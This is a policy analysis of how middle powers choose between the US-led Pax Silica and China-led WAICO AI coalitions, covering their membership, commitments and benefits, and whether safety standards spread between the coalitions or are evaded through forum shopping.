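# How Middle Powers Choose Between AI Governance Coalitions, and What Follows for Safety Standards

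## What middle powers are, and what they are choosing between

The United States leads Pax Silica and China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), two very new international coalitions on artificial intelligence. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding text on AI supply chains, in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. Thirty-five countries had by then signed a separate document, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership.

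Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Because the agreement is a treaty, governments must also approve it at home. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China had become the first to do so, and put the number of founding members at 38. The organisation was not yet fully operational at that point.

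Kazakhstan signed both the Pax Silica and WAICO texts within three weeks in the summer of 2026. On 22 October it was still the only one of the 25 Pax Silica signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Singapore, one of the original seven in Pax Silica, was considering an invitation to join WAICO in September, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Combining the two membership lists and counting Kazakhstan once leaves roughly 130 of the 193 members of the United Nations in neither coalition in the autumn of 2026.

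A country that belongs to several groups may carry good AI safety practices from one to another, or it may use the group with the lightest demands as an excuse to ignore the rest. It is hard to establish which is more likely.

### Who counts as a middle power

In the politics of AI, a middle power is a state that cannot build the whole AI supply chain itself but has assets that others want, such as minerals, money, talent, markets or a useful location. Taken literally, this definition covers every state, including the United States, whose chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan that in turn depend on Dutch machines. In practice, the term excludes the states that lead the two coalitions. The lower boundary is vaguer, since nobody has fixed how large a mineral deposit or market must be to give a state influence. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, groups middle powers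 with the "Global Majority", the poorer states of Africa, Asia and Latin America, because neither group is ever likely to host a laboratory that builds the most advanced models.

Scholars disagree more sharply about what middle powers are like. The older picture is of democracies such as Australia, Canada and Norway, which seek consensus and pay for things that benefit everyone. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, drew on it at Davos in January 2026 when he urged middle powers to act together, since "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Desrosiers and Cheeseman (2026) argue in *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers* that this picture is out of date because many middle powers are authoritarian, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. In their view, these states use foreign policy to keep the regime in power, which makes that policy short-sighted and changeable,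 and they ally with democracies to hedge.

If this is right, a group of middle powers would not necessarily press for stricter AI rules merely because its members are neither American nor Chinese. But the two coalitions do not divide by regime type. Qatar and the Emirates signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and Brazil signed the WAICO agreement. It therefore seems safer to define middle powers by their assets, and to treat regime type as one possible explanation of how they use them.

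*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) proposes a narrower term, "technological swing states", for middle powers that have their own technical capacity and room for manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. Its cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, which had all signed the Pax Silica Declaration by the end of February 2026. Room for manoeuvre therefore evidently does not mean staying outside, but it may mean joining late, or joining one side while still talking to the other.

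That behaviour is called hedging, which means keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either. Tran explains that states hedge because nobody knows which suppliers or rules will prevail, and a state that commits early may end up with the wrong equipment, incompatible regulations or the wrong partners. A government can hedge by joining both coalitions or neither, or by joining one and buying from the other. It does this to protect its supply of technology and its freedom of action, and it may do so without weakening any safety rules.

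### The forums that were already there

Both coalitions arrived in a crowded field. A government that joins neither can still work through these bodies:

- the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich market economies, adopted in 2019, and the Global Partnership on AI, which dates from 2020 and now sits within the OECD;
- the G7's Hiroshima process of 2023, with its voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI;
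- the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024 and admits states from outside Europe;
- the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023;
- the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and its scientific panel.

The new coalitions share far more members with these forums than with each other. All seven original signatories of Pax Silica belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and so do Brazil and Serbia, which signed the WAICO agreement. Officials from both camps therefore had a common forum before either coalition existed, and practices could pass between the camps through it as well as through Kazakhstan.

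The coalitions also offer different things. Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, describes a world in which states organise infrastructure through one coalition and governance through the other. Pax Silica deals mainly with chips, minerals, energy and computing sites. The WAICO agreement refers to international cooperation to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", in the words of China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On paper a state can want both without contradiction, but politically it is harder. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, described growing pressure on Kazakhstan to choose as Washington hardened its stance.

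Schoemaker objects to the choice itself. In two weeks of July 2026, governments heard the UN's case for a forum open to all states, China's case for WAICO, and a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body funded by the AI industry. Pax Silica had been recruiting since December. Schoemaker argues that for a state with few specialists, each of these amounts to the same question of whose design to endorse, and that this framing hides the option of bargaining over the design. The objection has force, but about 130 states are outside both coalitions, which suggests that many governments have not yet felt obliged to choose.

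### Four kinds of safety standard

A safety standard is any agreed rule or method for finding and limiting harm from AI. The term covers at least four different things, and much of the confusion about which countries are "strict" comes from mixing them up.

Stated principles are sentences that governments endorse, such as the OECD's 2019 principles or the aims in the WAICO agreement. Signing them requires little of a government, and a government can't easily fail to meet them. They can still matter later, when someone drafting a law needs wording that other governments have already accepted.

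Reporting duties require a developer to tell an authority or the public certain facts about a system, such as that it exists, how it did in safety tests, and what went wrong. China requires firms to file algorithms with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

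Test methods specify how to examine a system. For AI models, this is usually a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The method fixes the tasks, the help the model receives and the scoring, so that two laboratories testing the same model should reach similar results. No one has to use a method or act on the result. Government AI institutes have developed some of these methods together through an international testing network.

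Binding law carries penalties. The EU's AI Act is the best-known example, and it also uses the other kinds by requiring documentation and, for some systems, outside audits.

A country can be strict in one area of AI governance and lax in another because each requires different resources and burdens different people. Agreeing on principles takes diplomats. Reporting duties require an office that can understand the reports, and they have an effect only where the law can reach developers. Test methods require scarce specialists, computing power and access to the models. Passing a law requires a legislature willing to upset those it regulates, which is much easier when the firms are foreign. A state with no AI industry can therefore pass a strict law while bearing little of the burden itself, and have nobody able to check compliance.

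The large powers are uneven too. The American reporting duty ended in 2025, but the Commerce Department kept its testing centre under a new name. Tran points out that the EU's AI Act requires a lot of documentation but limits disclosure to what is "strictly necessary" without defining the phrase, so firms can claim trade secrecy with little evidence.

Tran also explains why a middle power might have the most influence on test methods. Even developers cannot fully explain how a large model works, so regulators must rely on procedure, much as they approve medicines based on trials without fully understanding how the drugs work. Authority then passes to whoever runs the audits and issues the certificates. A country that both camps trust could certify systems for both. The argument depends on the certifier getting access to the models, which developers and their home governments may refuse.

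### How a practice could spread

Diffusion is the spread of a practice from one country or body to others that share members with it. It can happen by at least three routes, which need not operate together.

The simplest way for a procedure to spread between bodies is through the officials who attend them. A ministry sends the same few officials to every meeting on AI. They learn a procedure in one body, perhaps a form for reporting incidents, and use it when they draft guidance at home. When another body asks them for a proposal, they offer the text they already have. This takes little persuasion because a finished draft saves work.

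Joint tests work more slowly but probably have a more lasting effect. For example, two institutes might run the same evaluation on the same model and get different scores. They trace the difference to the number of attempts each allowed the model, agree on a number and rerun the test. The next institute to take part adopts the same method, because otherwise the others couldn't use its results.

Market rules can spread through firms. David Vogel, an American political scientist, described how in *Trading Up* (1995) and named the process the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. A large, rich market sets a demanding rule, and foreign producers redesign their goods to keep selling there. Once they have paid for the redesign, they gain if their home government imposes the same rule on local competitors that have not. Vogel found that German carmakers, which were already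 building cars to meet American limits, favoured tighter European limits, while their French and Italian rivals resisted them.

The effect occurs only if the strict market is too big to abandon and making two versions costs more than making one. The second condition is doubtful for AI, because a developer that serves its model from its own computers can switch a feature off in one country and leave it on in another. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer does not control which version is in use.

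Diffusion can spread weak procedures as readily as strong ones, and officials have no safety rules to copy from a coalition whose members have not agreed on any.

### How a country could avoid the strict rule

Forum shopping means choosing, among overlapping bodies, the one whose rules suit you best. Marc Busch, a scholar of trade policy, examined the practice in a 2007 article on trade disputes. Members of a regional agreement such as NAFTA, the former pact between the United States, Canada and Mexico, could bring a complaint there, at the World Trade Organization, or nowhere. Busch argued that a government considers the precedent a ruling would set as well as its chances of winning. The complainant can use a WTO ruling in later disputes with many other countries, but those countries can also use it against the complainant. A government with measures like the one it is challenging may therefore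 prefer a regional ruling that few others can use, or no ruling.

The idea needs some adjustment for AI. Busch's governments were bringing complaints and wanted a judgment, which a non-binding declaration like Pax Silica's doesn't provide. A government could instead use its membership in one body to justify avoiding another's stricter rules. Suppose it belongs to one body that asks developers to report serious incidents and another that asks only for a statement of principles. If no rule ranks the two, it can decline the reporting duty and cite the principles as proof that it takes safety seriously. Busch's point about precedent still applies, since a government may avoid even a rule it could meet today if the rule would tie it to partners whose later demands it cannot foresee.

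Firms can also shop among countries, by releasing a product first, setting up a subsidiary or building a data centre where the rules are weakest. Governments that want the investment may loosen their rules to attract it. Vogel called this the Delaware effect, after the American state whose company law draws businesses from other states. Cheap power and access to advanced chips also strongly influence where firms build data centres, and a foreign buyer may need an American export licence for the chips.

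*All Politics Is Global* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, argues that the governments with the largest markets decide whether common rules emerge. This is a reason not to treat either mechanism as a matter for middle powers alone. When the governments with the largest markets agree, others mostly follow, but when they disagree, each recruits allies to its own version and rival standards result. If smaller states are also at odds with the large ones, governments tend to sign what Drezner called sham standards, which have little or no monitoring. He had the United States and the European Union in mind, and China now has a market on the same scale.

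### What one would expect to see

The two mechanisms leave different traces.

| Where to look | If practices spread | If governments or firms shop for weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A country adds a safety practice after it joins, close in wording or procedure to what its partners use | A country drops a stricter commitment, or stops short of making one, after it joins a softer body |
| Public reasons | Officials credit joint tests or borrowed drafts | Officials cite membership elsewhere when they refuse a duty |
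| States in both coalitions | A method from one coalition appears in the work of the other | The state follows whichever text asks less on each point |
| Firms | Companies apply the strictest market's rules everywhere and ask their home governments to match them | Companies move releases, subsidiaries or sites, and governments advertise light rules |
| Kinds of standard | Test methods and reporting duties converge | Principles multiply while reporting duties and laws stand still |

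The timing row is the most useful and the easiest to misread. Countries that join the same coalition often resemble each other beforehand, so similar rules among members are weak evidence of the coalition's influence unless the rules changed after the countries joined. A new voluntary guideline looks like diffusion in a country that had nothing before, but shopping is more likely if a ministry issues the guideline in place of a bill already before parliament.

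Governments may also join for chips, aid or trade and leave their safety rules unchanged, a possibility that recalls Drezner's sham standards. Membership would then closely follow the benefits, and nothing in the table would change in either direction. In late 2026 it is still early to tell these outcomes apart, because only one state is known to be in both coalitions and China ratified the WAICO agreement only in November. Much of the usable evidence has to come from the older forums and from earlier contests over rules for other technologies.

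## Pax Silica: what members pledge and what they receive

Pax Silica is the older of the two coalitions and reaches its first anniversary on 12 December 2026. It has produced three texts, and news reports have called each of them a Pax Silica declaration. A government joins by signing the Declaration of December 2025. The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, from June 2026, covers regulation and exports. At least eight of its 35 signatories have not signed the December 2025 Declaration, which has at most 27 signatories. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 covers the protection of technology and infrastructure. Only ten governments, all existing members, signed it.

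### Who has signed, and when

States signed the original Declaration in this order, with the running total in brackets:

- 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (7)
- 12 January 2026: Qatar (8)
- 14 January: the United Arab Emirates (9)
- 20 February: India (10)
- 17 March: Sweden (11)
- 16 and 17 April: Finland and the Philippines (13)
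- 6 May: Norway (14)
- 23 June: Germany and Greece (16), and the European Union as a body
- 26 June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal (24)
- 31 July: Italy (25)

The total matches the 25 signatories that ITIF counted in August. Lists from November have 27 entries, and the two extra are most likely the European Union and the Netherlands. If so, nobody has joined since July.

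Sources conflict on whether and when the Netherlands signed. Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, an early critique from the think tank ORF America, listed it among the states that signed at the launch. In the spring of 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* described it as a partner that had chosen not to sign despite repeated American overtures. The Italian outlet Start Magazine then reported, in *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, that the Dutch had signed in Washington in June, on the same day as Germany and Greece. But MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten new countries that week, and the list above already has ten without the Netherlands. Taiwan is a partner but has not signed the declaration. It endorsed the principles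 in a separate joint statement.

The early members seem to have been chosen for their capabilities. The Atlantic Council matched most of them to a role in the supply chain: Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, Israel and Britain design chips, India has engineers, Sweden makes 5G equipment, and the Gulf states have energy and capital. Capability explains the June intake less well. Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan have minerals and Panama has its canal, but it is less obvious what El Salvador or Paraguay adds to the supply chain.

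### What the Declaration commits a government to

Pax Silica members pledge very little in legal terms. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is little more than a page long, the signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage", and the firmest wording is "will endeavor" and "intend". The text sets up no secretariat, budget, voting rule or procedure for leaving. It also does not bar signatories from joining WAICO, although a draft letter on exclusive membership has since put their freedom to do so in doubt.

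Members can hope for access to AI technology. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack", meaning every layer from energy and chips to the most advanced AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about India, called this an about-turn. In January 2025 the Biden administration had put India in a middle tier of countries that could buy advanced chips only under licence, and the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. Still, a promise to endeavour does not oblige Washington to approve any particular sale, and the text does not define "trusted partners".

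In return, members are asked mostly for help with enforcement. They accept the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", which in practice means export controls and the screening of foreign investors. They also agree to coordinate against dumping, overcapacity and "non-market practices". These are the usual Western complaints about China's industrial policy, though China is not named.

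In the only clause on AI safety, the signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity. They do not commit to testing models, reporting incidents or telling other members about dangerous capabilities.

### The June statement on regulation

According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), the AI Opportunity statement was signed at the Washington summit of 25 and 26 June. The statement is also non-binding, and it is the only one of the first two texts that deals directly with how governments should regulate AI.

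In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and say they will explore jointly exporting "our AI stack" to other countries. They want more investment in trusted models, "including both open and closed-source models". They want builders and startups to be free "to test, deploy, and scale" their systems, but "test" here does not refer to model evaluation. The statement does not require anyone to examine a model before release or to report what goes wrong afterwards.

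MLex summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That is a fair account of its direction, but the statement does not require signatories to repeal laws or drop bills, and a government could argue that strict rules for a few dangerous systems are part of a "secure and trusted" ecosystem. The statement is more likely to affect domestic debate, because ministers who want to weaken an AI bill can now cite wording that 35 governments have accepted, and the text offers little support for strengthening one.

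### Whether the San Francisco Declaration changes this

The third text is more specific. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes it in detail, based on the State Department's release. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. These were the first ten states to sign the original Declaration, and they met at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The 15 states that joined from March onwards did not sign the new text, so the coalition now has something like an inner circle, whether or not anyone planned it.

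The ten governments agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that need protection. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capability whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect both. The agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

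The State Department's account of the third text contains no duty to test models or report incidents, so the text does not change the position on safety. The signatories do now refer to "Super Intelligence" supply chains, where the earlier texts referred to AI. Outside government, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people, and much of the literature on it is about losing control of such a system. The dangers listed in San Francisco are that outsiders might steal the technology, disrupt it or spy on the data passing through it. The list does not cover a model that misleads its users or behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

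One possible opening for safety standards is model evaluation, which officials will probably need when deciding whether a given model would give an adversary a military advantage. The text proposes five working groups, and the one on security and resilience would be the natural place for such work. The others would cover pro-innovation policy, adoption of the technology across the economy, supply-chain cooperation, and secure hubs for industry. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, promised "functional working groups" in remarks at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in early 2026, but they were still a proposal in November.

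Jiji Press reported in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) that observers saw the declaration as a message to Beijing, since the State Department released it four days before a US–China summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded ten days later in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calling the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain. That charge is easier to make against ten governments than against 25, and a middle power outside the ten may well question the value of its own signature.

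### Help with buying American hardware

The State Department helps signatories buy American AI products through a "concierge" service, the benefit closest to the promise of access. The service operates alongside the American AI Export Program, which the Commerce Department runs to sell packages of chips, models and software abroad.

The Atlantic Council found the two poorly connected. Firms from partner countries appear ineligible to join the consortia that put the packages together. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, announced a National Champions Initiative to bring such firms in, but the Commerce Department's guidance the following month did not mention it. Signatories can therefore expect help as customers but have no clear route to becoming suppliers. That matters for states such as South Korea and Sweden, which have their own companies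 to promote.

The service is available, but the Atlantic Council gave no example of a purchase made through it. The service does not replace an export licence, which the Commerce Department decides on separately.

### The 250 million dollar fund

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put 250 million dollars of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add much more. The fund would need that extra money, since a single advanced chip factory costs well over ten billion dollars.

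Before any of the intended 250 million dollars can be paid, Congress has to appropriate it and the department then has to commit it to a recipient through a grant or contract. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reviewed the public records in November and could not establish that Congress had appropriated any of the money. A Senate committee has called for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica, but it did so in explanatory material that Bureaucracy Times did not treat as an enacted requirement.

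Some of the promised money would come from members. Bean's later article, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written after the June summit, named Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala as proposed investors. For Singapore and the Emirates, the fund is more an investment than a source of aid, and it may give them some influence over where American-backed projects go. Poorer members such as the Philippines or Paraguay would be looking for aid, and they have the most to lose if the fund never materializes.

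### The Panama cargo scheme

The most detailed project is a system for checking cargo, beginning in Panama. The American government calls the platform Pax Pass and the wider network it hopes to build Silicon Highway. IANS, in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), reported the launch in June and put American assistance at 50 million dollars.

The platform would collect manifests, customs declarations and shipping records for a shipment of, say, chips or refined minerals. Cryptographic checks would show whether anyone had altered the records. Software would estimate the shipment's risk, and cargo that qualified would clear customs faster, so inspectors could spend their time on the rest. Panama's customs service would still make the legal decision.

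The State Department invited bids on 12 August and closed the competition eight days later. The public listing allowed up to three awards of up to 50 million dollars each, but gave the programme's estimated total funding as zero. The department told applicants that the 50 million would have to cover both the Panama pilot and any expansion to other countries. Bean puts the request at 50 billion dollars, which must be an error. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner, a commitment of funds or a start date, though it noted that there could be an award its search of public records had missed.

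Both the United States and Panama would gain from the scheme. Bean points out that tracking shipments in real time could help the United States enforce its export controls on chips and minerals. Panama would get quicker ports and better customs technology, but it would also have to decide who may see the commercial data and how a company could challenge a wrong risk score. According to Bean, the second phase would include countries that have not joined Pax Silica, such as Indonesia, so a country could benefit without being a member.

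### Training and a Philippine industrial zone

Two other projects are at an early stage. One is the Foundry School, a training programme that the State Department announced with Stanford University in June. Bean considered it one of the few notable outcomes and would like it expanded to meet demand from poorer countries.

The other is a proposed industrial zone of about 4,000 acres at New Clark City in the Philippines, for chip packaging, minerals processing and AI-related manufacturing. Bean thought it a good platform for partnerships with American companies, but these still had to be finalised. The zone is also controversial in the Philippines. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency in charge of the site, said in May that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied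 seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups object to the loss of land. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos were demonstrating against the plan as the ten governments, which did not include the Philippines, signed in San Francisco.

### Can it deliver?

In making the case for Pax Silica, Helberg told the Financial Times that no existing group had been built to manage the AI economy and that the G7 and G20 were unsuited to it, according to Start Magazine. He contrasts "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" that he associates with UN texts and thinks leads to "synchronized mediocrity". He also presents Pax Silica as an alternative to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, which he criticises for opacity and debt traps.

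The Atlantic Council added a more practical argument. Earlier American coalitions dealt separately with minerals, chips and networks, so a country could be a preferred partner in one and second-class in another. India, Singapore and the Emirates all resented their place in the middle tier of the 2025 chip rule. Covering every layer in one coalition lets Washington offer a partner technology in return for minerals or capital.

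Bean's first article, written soon after the launch, was sceptical about almost everything except the goal. The membership looked haphazard, with India absent and Canada, Taiwan and the European Union present only as guests. There were no concrete projects, and officials had told him privately that the preparation was extremely rushed. In the same week, Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China, which fit poorly with the coalition's aim of reducing dependence on that country. His most serious objection was that a mine or a chip plant requires a commitment of five to ten years, while the Trump administration had three left. Its tariffs were also hitting the partners it was courting. He wanted the United States to commit its own money and guarantee purchases, "rather than just one-way supplication".

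New members have answered some of the earlier criticism. India joined in February and the European Union in June, and the Latin American accessions partly address the Atlantic Council's complaint that members depended on outsiders for minerals. Canada and Mexico are still missing, which is odd for a supply-chain coalition led by the United States.

The charge that the Declaration is vague is harder to answer. Bean argues in his later article that a loose text is useful because the substance is in the deals that follow. The Declaration serves as a hub, and the United States then negotiates with each member over whatever that member does best. He calls Pax Silica the best-placed initiative of its kind, and warns that it will be undercut if partners see no clear benefits. His reply is reasonable, but it implies that signing secures nothing in particular and that a member's return depends on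 the separate deal it can strike. A country with a port, a mine or a sovereign wealth fund will therefore do better than one with nothing to offer beyond its signature.

Bean also set the first anniversary as the deadline for investment announcements, contracts to buy minerals, ground broken on specific projects, or at least a line in the American budget. With a week to go, the coalition has a third declaration and five proposed working groups, but the fund and the Panama scheme have no confirmed spending.

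Pax Silica's lack of common standards bears directly on safety. The Atlantic Council argued that even "an innovation-first coalition still needs standards", because an AI product that is ready for sale in the United States may not meet another country's rules. It suggested that Pax Silica could grow into a common regulatory zone. This commercial argument may carry more weight with the present administration than one based on risk. Suppliers would much rather pass one test than 25, but members could also spare them the trouble by agreeing to require no test, and the June statement leans in that direction. Members would have to choose between these options in the working group on pro-innovation policy, which does not exist yet.

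## WAICO: what members pledge and what they receive

WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. Its members signed a treaty that provides for a council, a secretariat and a headquarters in Shanghai, none of which Pax Silica has. The practical difference is smaller so far, because as of early December 2026 China is the only state known to have ratified the treaty, and the most concrete benefits on offer are promises from China rather than from WAICO.

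### From a speech to a treaty

Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi Jinping took the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 the Chinese government was speeding up preparations, and CGTN (2026), the English-language arm of China's state broadcaster, presented the body as an answer to poorer countries' calls to close the digital divide.

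The proposal grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023 at a forum for China's Belt and Road partners. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, highlights two of the initiative's principles. These are that national sovereignty should be respected wherever AI is in use, and that AI should be a global public good developed under the UN. The initiative also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. WAICO keeps the principles, but Caixin Global describes it as operating outside the UN system. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, seems to accept this. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he attended the signing and called the organisation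 a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

### Who has signed

SESEC lists the signatories by name, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the dates of the later signatures. The running total is in brackets:

- 16 July 2026: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in Asia; Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia in Africa; Belarus, Russia and Serbia; Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela (29)
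- 30 July: Dominica (30)
- 31 July: Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (37)
- by 19 August: one more state (38)

*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total of 38 signatories, which the Chinese government still used in November. SESEC's list has only 37, so it is unclear who the 38th is. As with Pax Silica, recruitment seems to have stalled after a busy summer.

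SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's land and people. On current figures, their share of the world's population is closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40 per cent of the members' total population. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba are under heavy American sanctions and could not have joined Pax Silica, so their signatures are weak evidence of how states choose. The decisions of Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Vietnam are more interesting because these countries have real alternatives.

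### Ratification

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026), which legislates between the full parliament's annual sessions, approved the agreement on 6 November. Its one-sentence decision attaches no reservations. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would keep working to get the organisation running (Yicai, 2026). China appears to be the only country to have ratified the agreement so far.

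Official Chinese statements refer to 38 "founding members", but these states are so far signatories to a treaty that is very probably not in force, since a treaty with dozens of parties almost never enters into force on a single ratification. Until it does, under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't have to carry out the terms.

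Ratification gives each government a second chance to decide, whereas the Pax Silica declaration has no ratification stage. A government that comes under American pressure, or loses interest, can leave the agreement with its parliament for years without announcing a withdrawal. The number of ratifications by the end of 2027 will therefore be a better measure of support than the number of signatures.

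### What the treaty sets up

The council makes decisions and the secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC. The council can also create working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the council can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. Observer status could suit a government that wants to follow the work without choosing a side, although the American draft letter on exclusive membership may make even observer status uncomfortable.

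China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its members are to promote cooperation and "global governance" on AI and keep the technology's development healthy and orderly. According to SESEC's summary, they also commit to national sovereignty, respect for different civilisations and a non-discriminatory environment for AI development. The non-discrimination commitment is presumably aimed at American restrictions on chips.

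The treaty has clauses on decision-making and membership (CCTV News, 2026, in Chinese). But the official summaries omit most of what a finance or justice ministry would ask about, including how the council votes, what members pay, how a state withdraws and how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect.

The voting rule matters most for smaller members. If the council decides by consensus, Lesotho can block a proposal as easily as China can, and the organisation will probably adopt few strict rules. Under majority voting, China would need to persuade about twenty governments, many of which it lends to or trades with heavily. Money could matter as much as votes, because a host state that pays for the building and most of the staff usually has a large say in what the secretariat works on, whatever the treaty's terms.

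### Whether members must do anything about safety

The treaty appears to create no duty to test models, report incidents or accept outside audits. Neither the Chinese foreign ministry nor SESEC mentions one in its published summary, and both would probably have mentioned a new reporting duty on 38 countries. CCTV News presented the lack of burdens as an attraction, reporting that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development.

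In the treaty, members endorse safe, ethical and trustworthy AI and agree to reduce risks. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Harmonised standards could include methods for model evaluation, but they could just as well cover data formats and the connections between chips and software, where the commercial interest is greater.

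China has set out more demanding ideas elsewhere. On the day of Li's proposal, the conference released a thirteen-point action plan, which Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives in full. Under its point on security, governments would manage AI systems by category and level of risk, set up a system for testing and assessing risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. They would also make AI services traceable, so that investigators could follow misuse to its source. Public bodies that use AI would evaluate their systems regularly. Another point proposes platforms for the "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, so that a test in one country would count in another.

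If WAICO's council adopted even half of this, the organisation would have a safety programme well beyond anything in the three Pax Silica texts. But the action plan is addressed to governments and companies in general, and WAICO members did not sign it. In July 2026, CCTV News listed the organisation's priorities as training and other help for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with buyers, and support for the UN's development goals and its Global Digital Compact. The list did not include testing or the guidelines that Ma had put first a year earlier. WAICO seems to have shifted its emphasis from writing rules to supplying technology, which is probably what most members wanted.

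### What China has offered

Xi made the main offers when he opened the 2026 conference, the day after the signing. According to Caixin Global, China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. It will open AI application centres with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American bloc CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It will also install Mazu, an early-warning system for dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

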